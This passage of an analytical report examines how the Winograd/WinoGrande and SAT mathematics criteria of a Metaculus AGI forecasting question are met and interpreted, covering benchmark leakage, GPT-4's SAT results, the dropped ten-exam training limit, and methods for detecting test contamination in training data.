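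UNICORN's developers trained it on problems of the same kind and format as the test. Sakaguchi and colleagues measured how much such training helps. RoBERTa scored 50.4% after training on 160 questions, 67.6% after 2,558 and 79.1% after 40,938. The type of question also made a large difference. RoBERTa scored 74.7% after training on 10,234 unfiltered questions, but did no better than chance after training on the 9,248 filtered ones. It seems to have learned mostly from the kind of question that the AfLite filter rejects. Either the filtered questions are too hard for a model like RoBERTa to learn from, or much of its 79.1% came from shortcuts that the filter did not remove.

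Scores also depend on how the tester asks the questions. Google's open model Gemma 2 27B scored 83.7% on WinoGrande according to its developers, but Gevers and colleagues measured only 66%. The corresponding figures for Meta's LLaMA 2 70B were 80.2% and 78%. A claim to have reached 90% is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the method.

### Leakage in the two sets

The original schemas have been online since about 2011, and hundreds of articles quote them. RedPajama, a large public collection of training text, contains 58.2% of the schemas, and The Pile, another such collection, contains around 30%. WinoGrande has leaked much less. Gevers and colleagues searched both collections for its 1,267 validation questions and found 22 in RedPajama, all from academic papers, and none in The Pile. OpenAI reported an overlap of about 0.9% between WinoGrande and GPT-4's training data.

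Emami and colleagues searched for near matches because a search for exact copies misses sentences that describe the same situation in other words. They took the two main verb phrases of each test sentence, such as "couldn't lift" and "was so heavy", and looked for training sentences that contained both in the same order and within ten words of each other. They then ranked the matches with a formula used by search engines. They searched the training data of both RoBERTa and BERT, an earlier model trained on much less text.

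| Model and test set | Accuracy with a match | Accuracy without a match |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, original set | 79.2% (53 sentences) | 69.5% (220) |
| RoBERTa, original set | 91.7% (252) | 85.7% (21) |
| BERT, WinoGrande | 59.1% (220) | 53.7% (1,047) |
| RoBERTa, WinoGrande | 55.8% (317) | 50.6% (950) |

The WinoGrande scores are low because neither model was trained on that set. Both models did better on sentences with a match, but each of the four gaps is smaller than two standard errors. The 85.7% score represents 18 correct answers out of 21, and one more would have raised it to 90.5%. When Emami and colleagues counted only close matches, the gap on WinoGrande grew to 12.6 points for BERT but shrank to less than one point for RoBERTa. They also acknowledge that the matched sentences might simply be easier. That is plausible, since people write more about everyday situations, which may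 be easier to work out.

Exact copies were less useful than near matches. For RoBERTa on the original set, the advantage disappeared when the comparison included only the closest matches, probably because a copied schema still contains the ambiguous pronoun. "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy" gives a model the question without the answer, while "Tom couldn't lift Melissa because she was so heavy" shows which person "heavy" describes. It is debatable whether near matches like this should count as leakage, because the purpose of training is to learn about the world from such sentences.

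### What happens when the wording changes

Gevers and colleagues paraphrased the WinoGrande validation set to create WinoWhat. WinoGrande has a blank where the original schemas have a pronoun, and in WinoWhat the blank always comes at the end of the text. Five language models drafted the paraphrases. The researchers picked the best draft for each question, corrected 433 of these drafts by hand and dropped 82 questions because the originals were faulty.

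All ten models in the main comparison scored 6 to 12 points lower on the paraphrases. LLaMA 2 70B fell from 78% to 70%, and OPT 66B, an older Meta model, fell from 69% to 58%. If the models had understood the sentences, a change of wording should have made little difference.

To test whether memorisation was responsible, the researchers paraphrased two more samples of 100 questions, one from the heavily leaked original set and one from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers were never public. LLaMA 2 70B dropped from 88% to 66% on the first and from 79% to 70% on the second. The larger drop on the original set is consistent with models having partly memorised it. Memorisation can't explain the whole effect, because scores also fell on questions that had almost certainly not leaked. The open model Pythia 12B fell from 63% to 52% on the validation set, though none of those questions were in its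 training data, The Pile.

The experiment has a weakness that makes these drops hard to interpret. The researchers never asked the models a question. They compared the probabilities that a model assigns to words, and they had to change the method along with the wording. For the original sentences, they filled in each option and added up the log-probabilities of the words that followed:

score(c) = Σ log p(wₜ | earlier words, with c in the blank).

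In the trophy example, this method compares the probability of "is too large" after "because the trophy" with its probability after "because the suitcase". When the blank comes last, no words follow it, so Gevers and colleagues scored the option itself. A model might then prefer "suitcase" just because it is a more common word than "trophy", a bias that the first method largely avoids. The researchers think the second method better measures whether a model has resolved the reference, and that it may account for part of the drop. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the scoring. It also covered only open models that score well below 90%, so it provides little evidence about systems that might meet the criterion.

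### What a "robust version" requires

The Metaculus question's author presumably meant "robust" to exclude the original set. RoBERTa had reached 90.1% on that set in November 2019, two months before the question opened, so the criterion would already have been met. WinoGrande was then the obvious alternative, and the best model on it was 15 points behind humans.

WinoGrande's robustness is open to dispute. Kocijan and colleagues found questions that a search engine could answer, such as one in which the word "nerves" identifies the man with anxiety rather than the man with bipolar disorder. In another, the system must decide whether waiters can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because the tables or the tablecloths "were square", but the sentence already contains the answer. The 82 faulty questions that Gevers and colleagues dropped make up 6.5% of the validation set. Questions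 like these could account for much of the 10% that a system is allowed to get wrong.

The criterion also accepts a comparable dataset, so a panel could use new questions instead. Davis wrote 60 more schemas in 2015 and kept them unpublished, which would avoid most of the leakage. But with 60 questions the standard error near the pass mark is about four points, so a system whose true accuracy is 87% would often reach 90% by luck. The creators meant a small set only to tell machines scoring around 50% from humans scoring around 95%, and a hundred questions are plenty for that.

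A stricter rule would give credit only when a system gets both sentences of a pair right. Guessing would then score 25% instead of 50%, and a system relying only on cues unaffected by the changed word would score zero. This rule can't be applied to the filtered WinoGrande questions because so many of them no longer have their paired sentence.

### Whether a pass shows common sense

Some researchers doubted the test from the start. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in an email that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for this one type of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Others suggested requiring systems to explain their answers, but the test's creators decided against it because they had no clear way to mark explanations.

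Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had written the fullest account of the challenge with Levesque in 2012, came to agree with the doubters. In a 2021 commentary in Communications of the ACM, Morgenstern wrote that several systems matched humans on the original challenge without being capable of commonsense reasoning, and she welcomed WinoGrande as an attempt to repair it. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which she and Davis wrote with others the following year, noted that UNICORN had passed 90% on WinoGrande "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". They judged the challenge easy for humans and easy to mark, but not an adequate test of common sense. They cited experiments in which models that chose the right referent often couldn't pick out the correct explanation of why it was right.

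A system that reliably works out what pronouns refer to arguably has the ability that the test measures, even if it relies on statistics, and it is unclear why it should have to do so in the way people do. Kocijan and colleagues accept part of this argument. They admit that they were wrong to assume that a machine would need common sense to solve the schemas just because people seem to use it, and they think models that solve the existing schemas would probably solve new ones on other subjects. But they object to inferring general common sense from success on the schemas. A fine-tuned model may correctly resolve a pronoun that depends on small objects fitting into large containers, but fail to apply the same fact when it plans how to pack a box.

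The disagreement is therefore about whether the skill transfers, which researchers can test. Sakaguchi and colleagues found some transfer. A RoBERTa model trained first on WinoGrande scored 90.6% on a different task, identifying causes and effects, compared with 86.4% without that training. They cautioned that the two datasets might share the same kinds of shortcut. The paraphrase results suggest that transfer was poor in the open models, subject to the reservation about scoring. Most of this evidence is about models from GPT-3's time or soon after. A newer model could do far better on packing problems, but that wouldn't change what a Winograd score can establish by itself.

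The Metaculus criterion requires only the score, so a system that reached it through word statistics would pass. Kocijan and colleagues suggest testing common sense with more open-ended tasks, such as answering questions about a long document or carrying out a new job from spoken instructions. Someone would then have to judge the results, a problem with the Turing test that Levesque had wanted to avoid.

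## The SAT mathematics criterion and its limit of ten exams

The SAT can be graded with an answer key instead of a panel of judges, and there are published statistics on how human students do. In 2023, language models reached the score that the Metaculus question requires. But no leading developer seems to have shown that its model also met the original limit of fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data.

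### The exam and the pass mark

The College Board, an American nonprofit, runs the SAT and reports mathematics scores on a scale from 200 to 800. *GPT takes the SAT* (Suresh and Rawat, 2024) describes the College Board's 2016 redesign of the exam. The number of mathematics questions rose from 54 to 58, in two parts instead of three, and students no longer lost points for wrong answers. They could use a calculator in only one of the two parts. The new exam added trigonometry and complex numbers and put more weight on graphs, data analysis and word problems.

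The criterion specifies a "circa-2015-2020" exam, which could come from before or after the redesign. Scores from the two periods aren't equivalent, and the College Board publishes tables for converting between them. Setting the pass mark as a percentile avoids most of this difficulty. The system has to match the 75th percentile of human students in the year of the exam, which Metaculus gave as a score of 600 for 2016.

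In the redesigned exam, each correct answer is worth roughly ten points. The scale starts at 200, and GPT-4 scored 710 in OpenAI's test with 51 correct answers out of 58. If scores rise in a straight line between those two points, the 600 needed to pass takes about 40 correct answers. Real conversion charts aren't quite straight, but a system can get around 18 questions wrong and still pass.

The system has to attempt the full section, including the questions with graphs. It also has to work from images of the exam pages, which means reading fractions, exponents and diagrams. That was demanding in January 2020, when the best-known language models handled only text. The criterion doesn't specify whether a system may run code during the part where students can't use a calculator.

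### GPT-4's result

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored 700 in SAT mathematics, around the 89th percentile. GPT-3.5 scored 590, around the 70th percentile, so the pass mark fell between the two scores. A version of GPT-4 without access to the figures scored 690.

OpenAI took its exams either from official past papers or from commercial study books of 2022–2023, so the SAT paper may have been an imitation of the real exam. Before each question, the prompt showed GPT-4 some worked examples from a similar exam. GPT-4 then wrote an explanation, and OpenAI took its answer from that. To avoid tuning the method to the test, OpenAI tested its prompts on one exam paper and then ran GPT-4 once on a different paper for the final score.

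The procedure departs from the Metaculus criterion in a few ways. OpenAI converted the number of correct answers to a score using a chart from a sample SAT that a test-preparation site had republished, and compared that score with the latest available score distribution. These approximations hardly matter because the score is 100 points above the pass mark. More seriously, GPT-4 received the questions as typed text with the figures inserted, not as images of the pages.

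OpenAI did no training specifically for these exams, and it reports that GPT-4's exam ability came mainly from pretraining. Across all the multiple-choice exams, the model averaged 73.7% before the final stage of fine-tuning and 74.0% after it. In SAT mathematics, it answered 53 questions correctly before that stage and 50 after. Past SAT papers on the web would also enter a model's training data during pretraining.

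A February 2026 copy of Guinness World Records' *Highest AI score in the SAT* still listed GPT-4 as the record holder, with 1410 on the whole exam. Later models could probably have beaten this score, but developers seem to have moved on to harder tests.

### OpenAI's check for leaked questions

To check whether exam questions had leaked into GPT-4's pretraining data, OpenAI removed the spaces and symbols from both. It then picked three random 50-character strings from each question and searched the data for them. It counted a question as leaked if any of the three appeared.

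The search found matches for four of the 58 SAT questions. GPT-4 answered all four correctly, along with 47 of the other 54. Leaving out the four lowered its score from 710 to 700, and OpenAI reported the lower figure.

*GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a critique of the report, called this method "superficial and sloppy". Its main weakness is that it can miss reworded questions. If a copy had at least one character changed in every 50, no string would match. *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4* points out a further problem with picking strings at random. A long bar exam question may contain 1,500 different 50-character strings, and if only a tenth of them were in the training data, three random picks would miss them all 73% of the time (0.9³). This matters less for SAT mathematics questions, which are much shorter.

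The method can also raise false alarms. The stock phrase "Which of the following is equivalent to the expression above" has 51 letters, enough to produce a match by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that its search could flag false matches and miss real ones. It searched only for the questions, not the answers, and it didn't check the much smaller fine-tuning data.

Even so, leakage is unlikely to explain the whole result. After OpenAI removed the four matches, GPT-4 still had about ten more correct answers than it needed. For leakage to explain the result, the search must have missed about ten more questions that GPT-4 could answer only from memory.

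The check does little to show whether GPT-4 stayed within the ten-exam limit, however, because OpenAI searched only for questions from the exam it used as a test. GPT-4 could have trained on a hundred other SAT exams without the check finding a match.

### Later models on comparable exams

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-4o, took a practice test in a newer SAT format with two modules of 27 mathematics questions. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) reports that it answered 25 correctly in one module and 22 in the other, or 87.04% overall. The paper concludes that GPT-4o did slightly worse than GPT-4, which it lists at 87.5%. But that 87.5% is GPT-4's score of 700 divided by the maximum of 800, not its share of correct answers. GPT-4 had answered 87.9% of the questions correctly, on a different test. The results are too close to rank the two models.

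Recent evidence comes mostly from other countries' school-leaving exams. *Assessment of Evolving Large Language Models in Upper Secondary Mathematics* (2025) covers the advanced mathematics paper of the Finnish matriculation exam, which is marked out of 120. GPT-4 scored 64 on a 2021 paper in August 2023 and 93, enough for the highest grade, on a new paper that October. In January 2025, DeepSeek R1 got full marks on the autumn 2024 paper.

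The Korean university entrance exam matches the Metaculus conditions more closely, because researchers also tested models on images. Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, typed out all 46 questions within two hours of their release on 13 November 2025 and gave them to 24 models. The exam includes calculus, which the SAT does not. OpenAI's GPT-5 Codex scored 100% both on the Korean text and on images alone. Most of the other models scored between 70% and 90% on the text version, but Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 21.7%.

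Most of the commercial models did worse when the questions were given as images, although Google's Gemini models did better. Each image also showed only one question, whereas the Metaculus criterion calls for whole exam pages, so a system would also have to find each question and match it to its diagram. A model that gets full marks on the cropped images is unlikely to get 18 questions wrong because of this extra work.

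The small open model gpt-oss-20B scored 95.7% on the Korean text, and Pyeon and colleagues paid about one cent to run it on the whole exam. GPT-5 scored 82.6% on its lowest reasoning setting and 100% on its highest. By late 2025, then, there was little doubt that the best models could reach 600 in SAT mathematics.

Forecasters had been less certain a year earlier. Metaculus' *Will an AI system do credibly well on a full math SAT* was about whether this would happen by 2025. In a copy of the page from 30 December 2024, the question had closed but not yet resolved, and 394 forecasters put the probability at 70%. GPT-4 had scored 700 about 21 months earlier, so the remaining doubt was probably more about the question's conditions than the mathematics.

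### What the limit allowed

The original criterion described a system "having less than ten SAT exams as part of the training data". Other collections of mathematics problems were "fair game" if they were "arguably distinct" from SAT exams, so a developer could use as many textbooks, homework problems and competition questions as it liked. OpenAI, for example, added problems to GPT-4's pretraining data from two research datasets that are at least arguably distinct from the SAT: GSM-8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and MATH, which contains harder ones.

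The word "arguably" makes this exception generous, because a developer needs only a reasonable case that a collection is different. But the exception doesn't clearly cover the imitation papers in commercial study books. These aren't SAT exams, so they may not count towards the ten, but they are hardly distinct from the SAT because they are written to resemble it as closely as possible. The criterion could be read strictly, to exclude them, or leniently, to allow any number.

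The limit applied to SAT exams of any year, although the test itself had to come from about 2015 to 2020. A system could have trained on nine exams, including the one it was later tested on, and still have complied.

### When Metaculus removed it

The clause is in the question's original text and, unchanged, in Our World in Data's March 2023 copy. It is missing from copies of the question's page from February and March 2026. Readers quoted it in an online discussion that mentions an essay from June 2024, so Metaculus probably removed it between mid-2024 and early 2026, though those readers could have been quoting an older copy.

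Metaculus does not appear to have publicly explained why it dropped the clause. The most likely reason is that only a model's developer could check whether the model complied. Keeping the clause might have left the question open for years after systems had passed all four tests.

Removing it was still a substantial change to an open question because, unlike the change of title, it made the forecast event easier to achieve. A forecaster who expected models to master the mathematics quickly, but doubted that any laboratory would document a compliant training run, had a good reason to predict a late date before the edit but not after it. Forecasts made under the old and new wordings can't be compared directly.

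### How past exams get into the training data

Suresh and Rawat show how easy it is to find SAT papers online. To test whether the exam had become easier, they had GPT-4 take several SATs from each year between 2008 and 2023. They collected past exams and practice tests as PDFs from test-preparation sites. Even two a year would make 32 papers, 12 of them from 2015 to 2020.

Leakage could have distorted their own result. They treated GPT-4 as a test-taker of constant ability and concluded that the mathematics section had become 71 points easier. This method works only if GPT-4 was equally familiar with the exams from every year. If websites had posted more copies of the recent exams, GPT-4 could have scored higher on them even if they were no easier.

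A rough calculation shows how hard it is to stay under the limit by chance. Suppose there are 32 exams online, with five copies of each, and a program gathering web pages has a 10% chance of collecting any given copy. The chance that it collects at least one copy of a particular exam is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, so it would collect about 13 of the 32 exams. Its chance of collecting fewer than ten would be only about 10%. With 20 copies of each exam, it would collect about 28 exams, and its chance of staying under the limit would be negligible.

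The numbers of copies and the 10% are assumptions, and the copies may not be independent. Leaving out PDF files, as some collections of training text do, would not keep the material out, because tutoring sites and forums reproduce many individual questions on ordinary web pages, often with a worked solution.

The permitted amount is tiny compared with a modern training set. Nine exams of 58 questions contain 522 questions. At an assumed 100 tokens each, that is

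9 × 58 × 100 = 52,200 tokens.

Ten exams would make up about 3.5 billionths of a training set of 15 trillion tokens, the same proportion as one second in nine years. An auditor who read random passages would have almost no chance of finding them. Checking the limit requires a list of SAT questions and a search of the entire training set, which normally only the developer can do.

### What counts as an exam

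Even with full access to the training data, an auditor would need a rule for counting exams, because the clause refers to whole exams and questions often circulate separately. A website might reproduce 12 questions from an exam, or a single question with its solution.

GPT-4's four matched questions show how much the counting rule matters. Suppose its training data contained four questions from each of 32 SAT papers. If one question is enough for an exam to count, GPT-4 trained on 32 exams and broke the limit. If only complete papers count, it trained on none. If the auditor divides the total of 128 questions by 58, it trained on about 2.2 exams. The true number of questions is probably higher, because papers that have been online for years are likely to have leaked more than the one OpenAI selected. OpenAI has not published a count.

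Paraphrased questions make it harder to count the SAT exams in the training data. A tutor might take an SAT question about the cost of renting a boat and turn it into one about a bicycle, with new numbers. The wording no longer matches, but a student who has practised on the second question is well prepared for the first.

Developers can now produce such variations in bulk by asking a language model to write practice problems. If that model was trained on SAT papers, some of its problems will closely resemble them. A developer could then train a new model on a million of these imitation questions and truthfully report that its data contained no SAT exams, which would meet the limit as worded but defeat its apparent purpose.

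The few worked examples in OpenAI's prompt are another borderline case. They didn't change GPT-4's parameters, so they weren't training data in the usual sense, but they showed it how to answer that type of exam. A system with web access could even look up past exams during the test.

### Secrecy and incentives

Developers of leading models seldom publish their training data. OpenAI gave no details of how it built GPT-4's dataset, citing competition and safety. Its overlap figures are unusually specific for a commercial developer, but outsiders can't repeat the search.

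A company also has little reason to count the SAT exams in its data. In the comments on the Manifold question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one user bet that all current models had SAT questions in their training data and that nobody would exclude them just to satisfy Metaculus. Another comment was that developers would be reluctant to remove material that improves a model's mathematics.

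Removing only the SAT from the training data would probably be a small loss, since so much other mathematics is available. The greater burden would be finding the papers, repeating the search for every new model and documenting the result. In return, the developer could claim to have met one condition of a forecasting question, which few customers would care about.

Secrecy and lack of incentive are separate problems. If every laboratory had to open its training data to auditors, they could check whether each model stayed within the ten-exam limit, but they would probably find that most did not. A laboratory that chose to comply would still need a way to convince outsiders that it had.

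### Ways to comply

Before training starts, a developer could collect as many SAT papers as possible, search the training data for passages from them and delete the pages that match. This filter could be broad, because deleting some other pages by mistake does little harm. It could also remove any page that mentions the SAT alongside mathematics problems.

The limit allows up to nine exams, so the filter can miss some copies, but not many. Suppose the collected data includes 20 copies of each of 32 exams. If the filter has a 95% chance of catching each copy, the probability that it misses at least one copy of a given exam is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and about 21 exams will get through. At 99%, that probability falls to 18% and only about six get through. If the filter misses several copies for the same reason, such as a poor scan, the result would be less predictable.

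Training on an open corpus, text that anyone can download and search, would deal with the secrecy around training data. Outsiders could count the exams themselves and argue about the counting rule using the same evidence. But publishing the corpus would only reveal a breach of the limit, not prevent one, so text collected from the web would still need filtering. The developer would also have to publish the data used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, where practice problems are especially common.

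A training cut-off excludes SAT exams published after it, but the limit covers older exams too. Suresh and Rawat's collection goes back to 2008, so even a model with no data from after 2014 could have trained on well over nine exams. To comply through a cut-off alone, a developer would have to set it before SAT exams became common online, and would lose most of the web.

### A new exam or a limit on practice

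In an online discussion around the end of 2023, one participant suggested a simpler solution: use an SAT paper written after the model's training cut-off. The model can't have memorised questions that didn't exist when training ended, so nobody has to search its data. Another participant objected that this would be a different question. The criterion explicitly limited the number of SAT exams in the training data, and he would be very upset if a forecast of a later date failed because someone had changed the criterion. He also thought that a system's need for so much data was evidence against its generality.

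The first participant replied that he hadn't known about the clause. It made him expect a later date, but also think the criterion was poor. Both participants had a point, because a new exam paper prevents a system from remembering the test's questions, while the ten-exam limit restricts training on the test task, meaning practice on problems of the same kind and format.

A system can satisfy either rule while breaking the other:

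| SAT exams in the training data | Test paper | New-exam rule | Ten-exam limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 past papers | Written after the cut-off | Met | Broken |
| Five, including the test paper | Already seen | Broken | Met |
| Five past papers | Written after the cut-off | Met | Met |
| 200, including the test paper | Already seen | Broken | Broken |

Most human students, like those in the third row, do a few practice papers and then sit an exam they have never seen. Practice helps them too, and Suresh and Rawat cite a 2017 College Board announcement that preparation guides can raise scores. A model trained on hundreds of papers has had far more of that help than the students whose scores set the 75th percentile.

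The Korean experiment followed the new-exam rule almost perfectly, but it placed no limit on practice. The number, type and point value of each question in that exam stayed the same from 2022 to 2026, so past papers were especially useful practice. GPT-5 Codex's perfect score shows that it could solve problems it had not seen, but not how much of that ability came from earlier Korean papers and how much from mathematics in general.

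The new-exam rule is hard to meet in practice. The criterion specifies an SAT from about 2015 to 2020, and the College Board has since changed the format. Any real exam from that period predates the training of current models, so someone would have to write a new one in the old style and give it to enough students to establish the 75th percentile.

To measure the effect of practice directly, a developer could train two otherwise identical models, one with past SAT papers and one without, and give both the same new exam. If they scored about the same, the ten-exam limit would have made little difference to the result. If the model trained without past papers did much worse, the other model's score would partly reflect familiarity with the SAT. For a large model, this would mean paying for a second training run.

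## How leaked test questions are detected

How well anyone can tell whether a model trained on a particular exam depends on what they can examine. Developers can search the training data. Outsiders can sometimes obtain the probabilities that a model assigns to each token, but with most commercial models they see only the answers. An invented question in the style of the SAT shows how the methods work and where they fail:

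> A gym charges a one-time fee of $40 and $25 for each month of membership. If Maria paid a total of $240, for how many months was she a member?

### Matching text against the training data

The standard method is overlap matching, in which a program cuts the question into short sequences and looks for each one in the training data. OpenAI looked for 13 words in a row when it checked GPT-3's data, and for 50-character strings when it checked GPT-4's. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, use a more thorough version of the 50-character search. They take the string that starts at each word of the question and compute

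η = strings found in the data ÷ strings in the question.

A question counts as "clean" if η is below 20%, "dirty" if it is at least 80%, and "suspicious" in between. The gym question has 20 such strings, and an exact copy would match all of them, so η would be 100%. If the copy called the customer Elena instead of Maria, 11 of the 20 strings would no longer match and η would fall to 45%, making the question suspicious instead of dirty.

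A full paraphrase escapes altogether:

> Maria joined a fitness club. She paid $40 up front, then $25 a month, and has now spent $240. How long has she belonged?

This version shares no two consecutive words with the original. A Spanish translation would share little with the original besides the three amounts. But training on either one, with its solution, would be enough to prepare a model to answer the original.

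Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, used a language model to paraphrase test questions and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 13B on the results. Its score on GSM-8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. They also tested several detectors on paraphrases and Chinese translations of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of leaked questions it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 1. A search for ten matching words in a row scored 0 on both, and it raised false alarms on unrelated questions that listed the same answer options.

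Comparing embeddings catches more paraphrases, because texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. But it is hard to choose a similarity threshold. Yang and colleagues found that one low enough to catch paraphrased sociology questions would also flag many unrelated algebra questions. Their method uses embeddings only to retrieve the closest training texts, then asks a strong language model whether any of them is the same question. Its F1 was at least 0.94 in all three subjects they tried.

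This method revealed unintended leakage in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 exercises written by an OpenAI model. The set contained rephrased versions of 21 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Developers who use synthetic data like this can therefore train a model on test questions without collecting any page that contains them.

The filters that developers use have not caught up. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", texts that differ in wording but would teach a model to solve the test problem. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces set taken from programming competitions. They then ran published filters on the duplicates:

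| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (13 words in a row) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4 (50 characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tried, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The search covered all of Olmo 3's post-training data but only 1% of its pretraining data, and computing the embeddings still took two days on eight high-end processors. When Spiesberger and colleagues checked their automated judge against their own labels, it missed 30% of the looser matches among the CodeForces pairs, so the true number of duplicates is probably higher than the search found.

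A definition this broad raises a problem for the ten-exam limit. MBPP exercises are basic programming, so a large collection of code would probably contain their solutions. Similarly, nearly every algebra textbook has a problem about a joining fee and a monthly charge. The original criterion allowed textbooks, so an auditor who counted every semantic duplicate of an SAT question would include material the developer was allowed to use.

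### Counting exam questions in open text

Anyone can search an open corpus, but scanning tens of terabytes for every test question is too slow. Xu and colleagues solved this with an index, which is a compressed and rearranged copy of the text. Search time then depends on the length of the query, not the size of the collection. They indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on a single machine. The collection includes The Pile, a filtered web corpus called DCLM-baseline and three large web crawls from early 2025. Their public website can count how often a string occurs, usually within seconds.

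Xu and colleagues came closest to counting leaked exam questions when they checked *AGIEval* (2023), a benchmark that includes questions from the SAT and from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam. Depending on the corpus, between 0.8% and 3.6% of a sample of 1,000 questions were dirty. In one corpus, DCLM-baseline, 83% of the dirty questions from all the benchmarks they checked appeared with the correct answer. They gave no separate figure for the SAT, and nobody appears to have published a count of SAT exams in an open corpus.

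If the highest of those rates held for 32 SAT papers, about 67 of their questions would be in the corpus. That is little more than one exam's worth, but if the questions were scattered at random, about 28 of the papers would have at least one question in the corpus. The result would again depend on what counts as an exam.

An auditor could feasibly count leaked SAT questions by having a program search for each one. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) reports downloading 1,682 SAT mathematics questions from the College Board's question bank. The bank sorts questions by topic, skill and difficulty, so the auditor would also need the original papers to turn a count of questions into a count of exams. An exact search would miss some questions because websites write the same formula in different ways.

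For a closed model, even a perfect count of test questions in open text would be indirect evidence, since outsiders don't know which parts of the web its developer kept. Web searches have the same limit. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), researchers searched online for 513 MMLU questions and flagged the 13.8% for which the results contained much of the question's wording and the correct answer. Developers could have collected these questions, but the search doesn't show that any particular developer did.

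### Membership inference

Outsiders who can't see a model's training data can look for traces of it in the model. Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a given text was in the training data, usually from the probabilities that the model assigns to the text's tokens. Pretraining raises the probability of the text it covers, so a text from the training data should get higher probabilities than a new one.

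The difficulty is that some texts are easy to predict even for a model that has never seen them. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at the most surprising tokens. A new text will probably contain a few words that the model did not expect, while a familiar one should contain fewer. Their score is

Min-K%(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

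where the sum covers the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and E is the number of those tokens. They found that k = 20 worked best. In a ten-token passage, the score then depends on two tokens. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.001 and 0.004, the score is about −6.2. If it has seen the passage and gives them 0.05 and 0.08, the score is about −2.8. The auditor picks a threshold and treats any text that scores above it as seen.

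Researchers usually grade such detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. Shi and colleagues tested their method on old Wikipedia articles about events and on articles about events from 2023, which the models could not have seen, and it averaged 0.72. It reached 0.88 on 512-word extracts from books, but the seen books in that test were ones ChatGPT was already known to have memorised.

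Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) argued in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that the Wikipedia result came largely from the articles' dates. Articles about 2023 use different names and phrases from older ones, so a detector can succeed by telling new text from old. For a fairer test, they took both groups from The Pile, whose training and held-out parts come from the same sources. On the largest model they tried, with 12 billion parameters, Min-K% had an AUC of 0.521 across the whole collection and 0.495 on its mathematics problems. The four other methods they tested were mostly no better.

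Part of the explanation is that developers usually pretrain a model on each text only about once, in an enormous collection, so a single text leaves little trace. Seen and unseen texts also overlap. In the mathematics problems, 73% of the seven-word sequences in an average held-out text also occurred somewhere in the training data. Small edits also easily misled the methods. When Duan and colleagues changed a tiny fraction of the tokens in a text from the training data, detectors often classified it as unseen more confidently than texts that really were unseen.

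SAT questions would be especially hard to check for leaks. The gym question, for example, is only 30 words long, and Shi and colleagues found that short texts are harder to classify. It also consists of common words, and *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Min-K% tends to misclassify unseen texts made up of common words as training data.

Results since then have been modest. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), Min-K% averages between 0.56 and 0.62 on five open models, depending on the length of the text, and between 0.53 and 0.58 on paraphrases. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried training many reference models for comparison, which takes much more computation. This worked better than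 chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

Pooling many texts helps because the weak signals from each one add up. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference works on language models only when the auditor tests multiple documents together. An auditor could pool all the SAT papers from 2015 to 2020 and perhaps establish that the model had seen some of them, but not how many.

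### Leakage through reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can leak a test question without making its text more probable to the model. Suppose a developer puts the gym question in a set of practice problems. The model writes an attempt, a program checks whether the final answer is eight, and the algorithm reinforces the reasoning that led to correct answers. This training doesn't reward the model for predicting the words of the question, which is the kind of learning that Min-K% and similar scores are meant to detect.

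*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that existing detectors perform close to random guessing on questions leaked during reinforcement learning, and proposes a new method, Self-Critique, that improves the AUC by up to 30%. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for unusual patterns in the model's internal layers. Its detector also outperformed earlier ones, but it needs access to those layers, which companies with closed models don't give to outsiders.

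Spiesberger and colleagues found that a reinforcement learning dataset for Olmo 3 contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had reported scores on this benchmark, among others. The error was discovered because the dataset was public, and the team has since corrected it.

### Testing the order of the questions

Most membership scores can't give a reliable probability that the auditor is wrong. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) shows how to calculate this probability using the published order of the questions in a file. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has memorised part of the file may assign it a higher probability than other orders, while a model that has never seen the file has no basis for doing so.

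The auditor joins the questions together in their published order and records the probability that the model assigns to the whole text. The auditor then shuffles the questions m times and does the same for each shuffle. The p-value is

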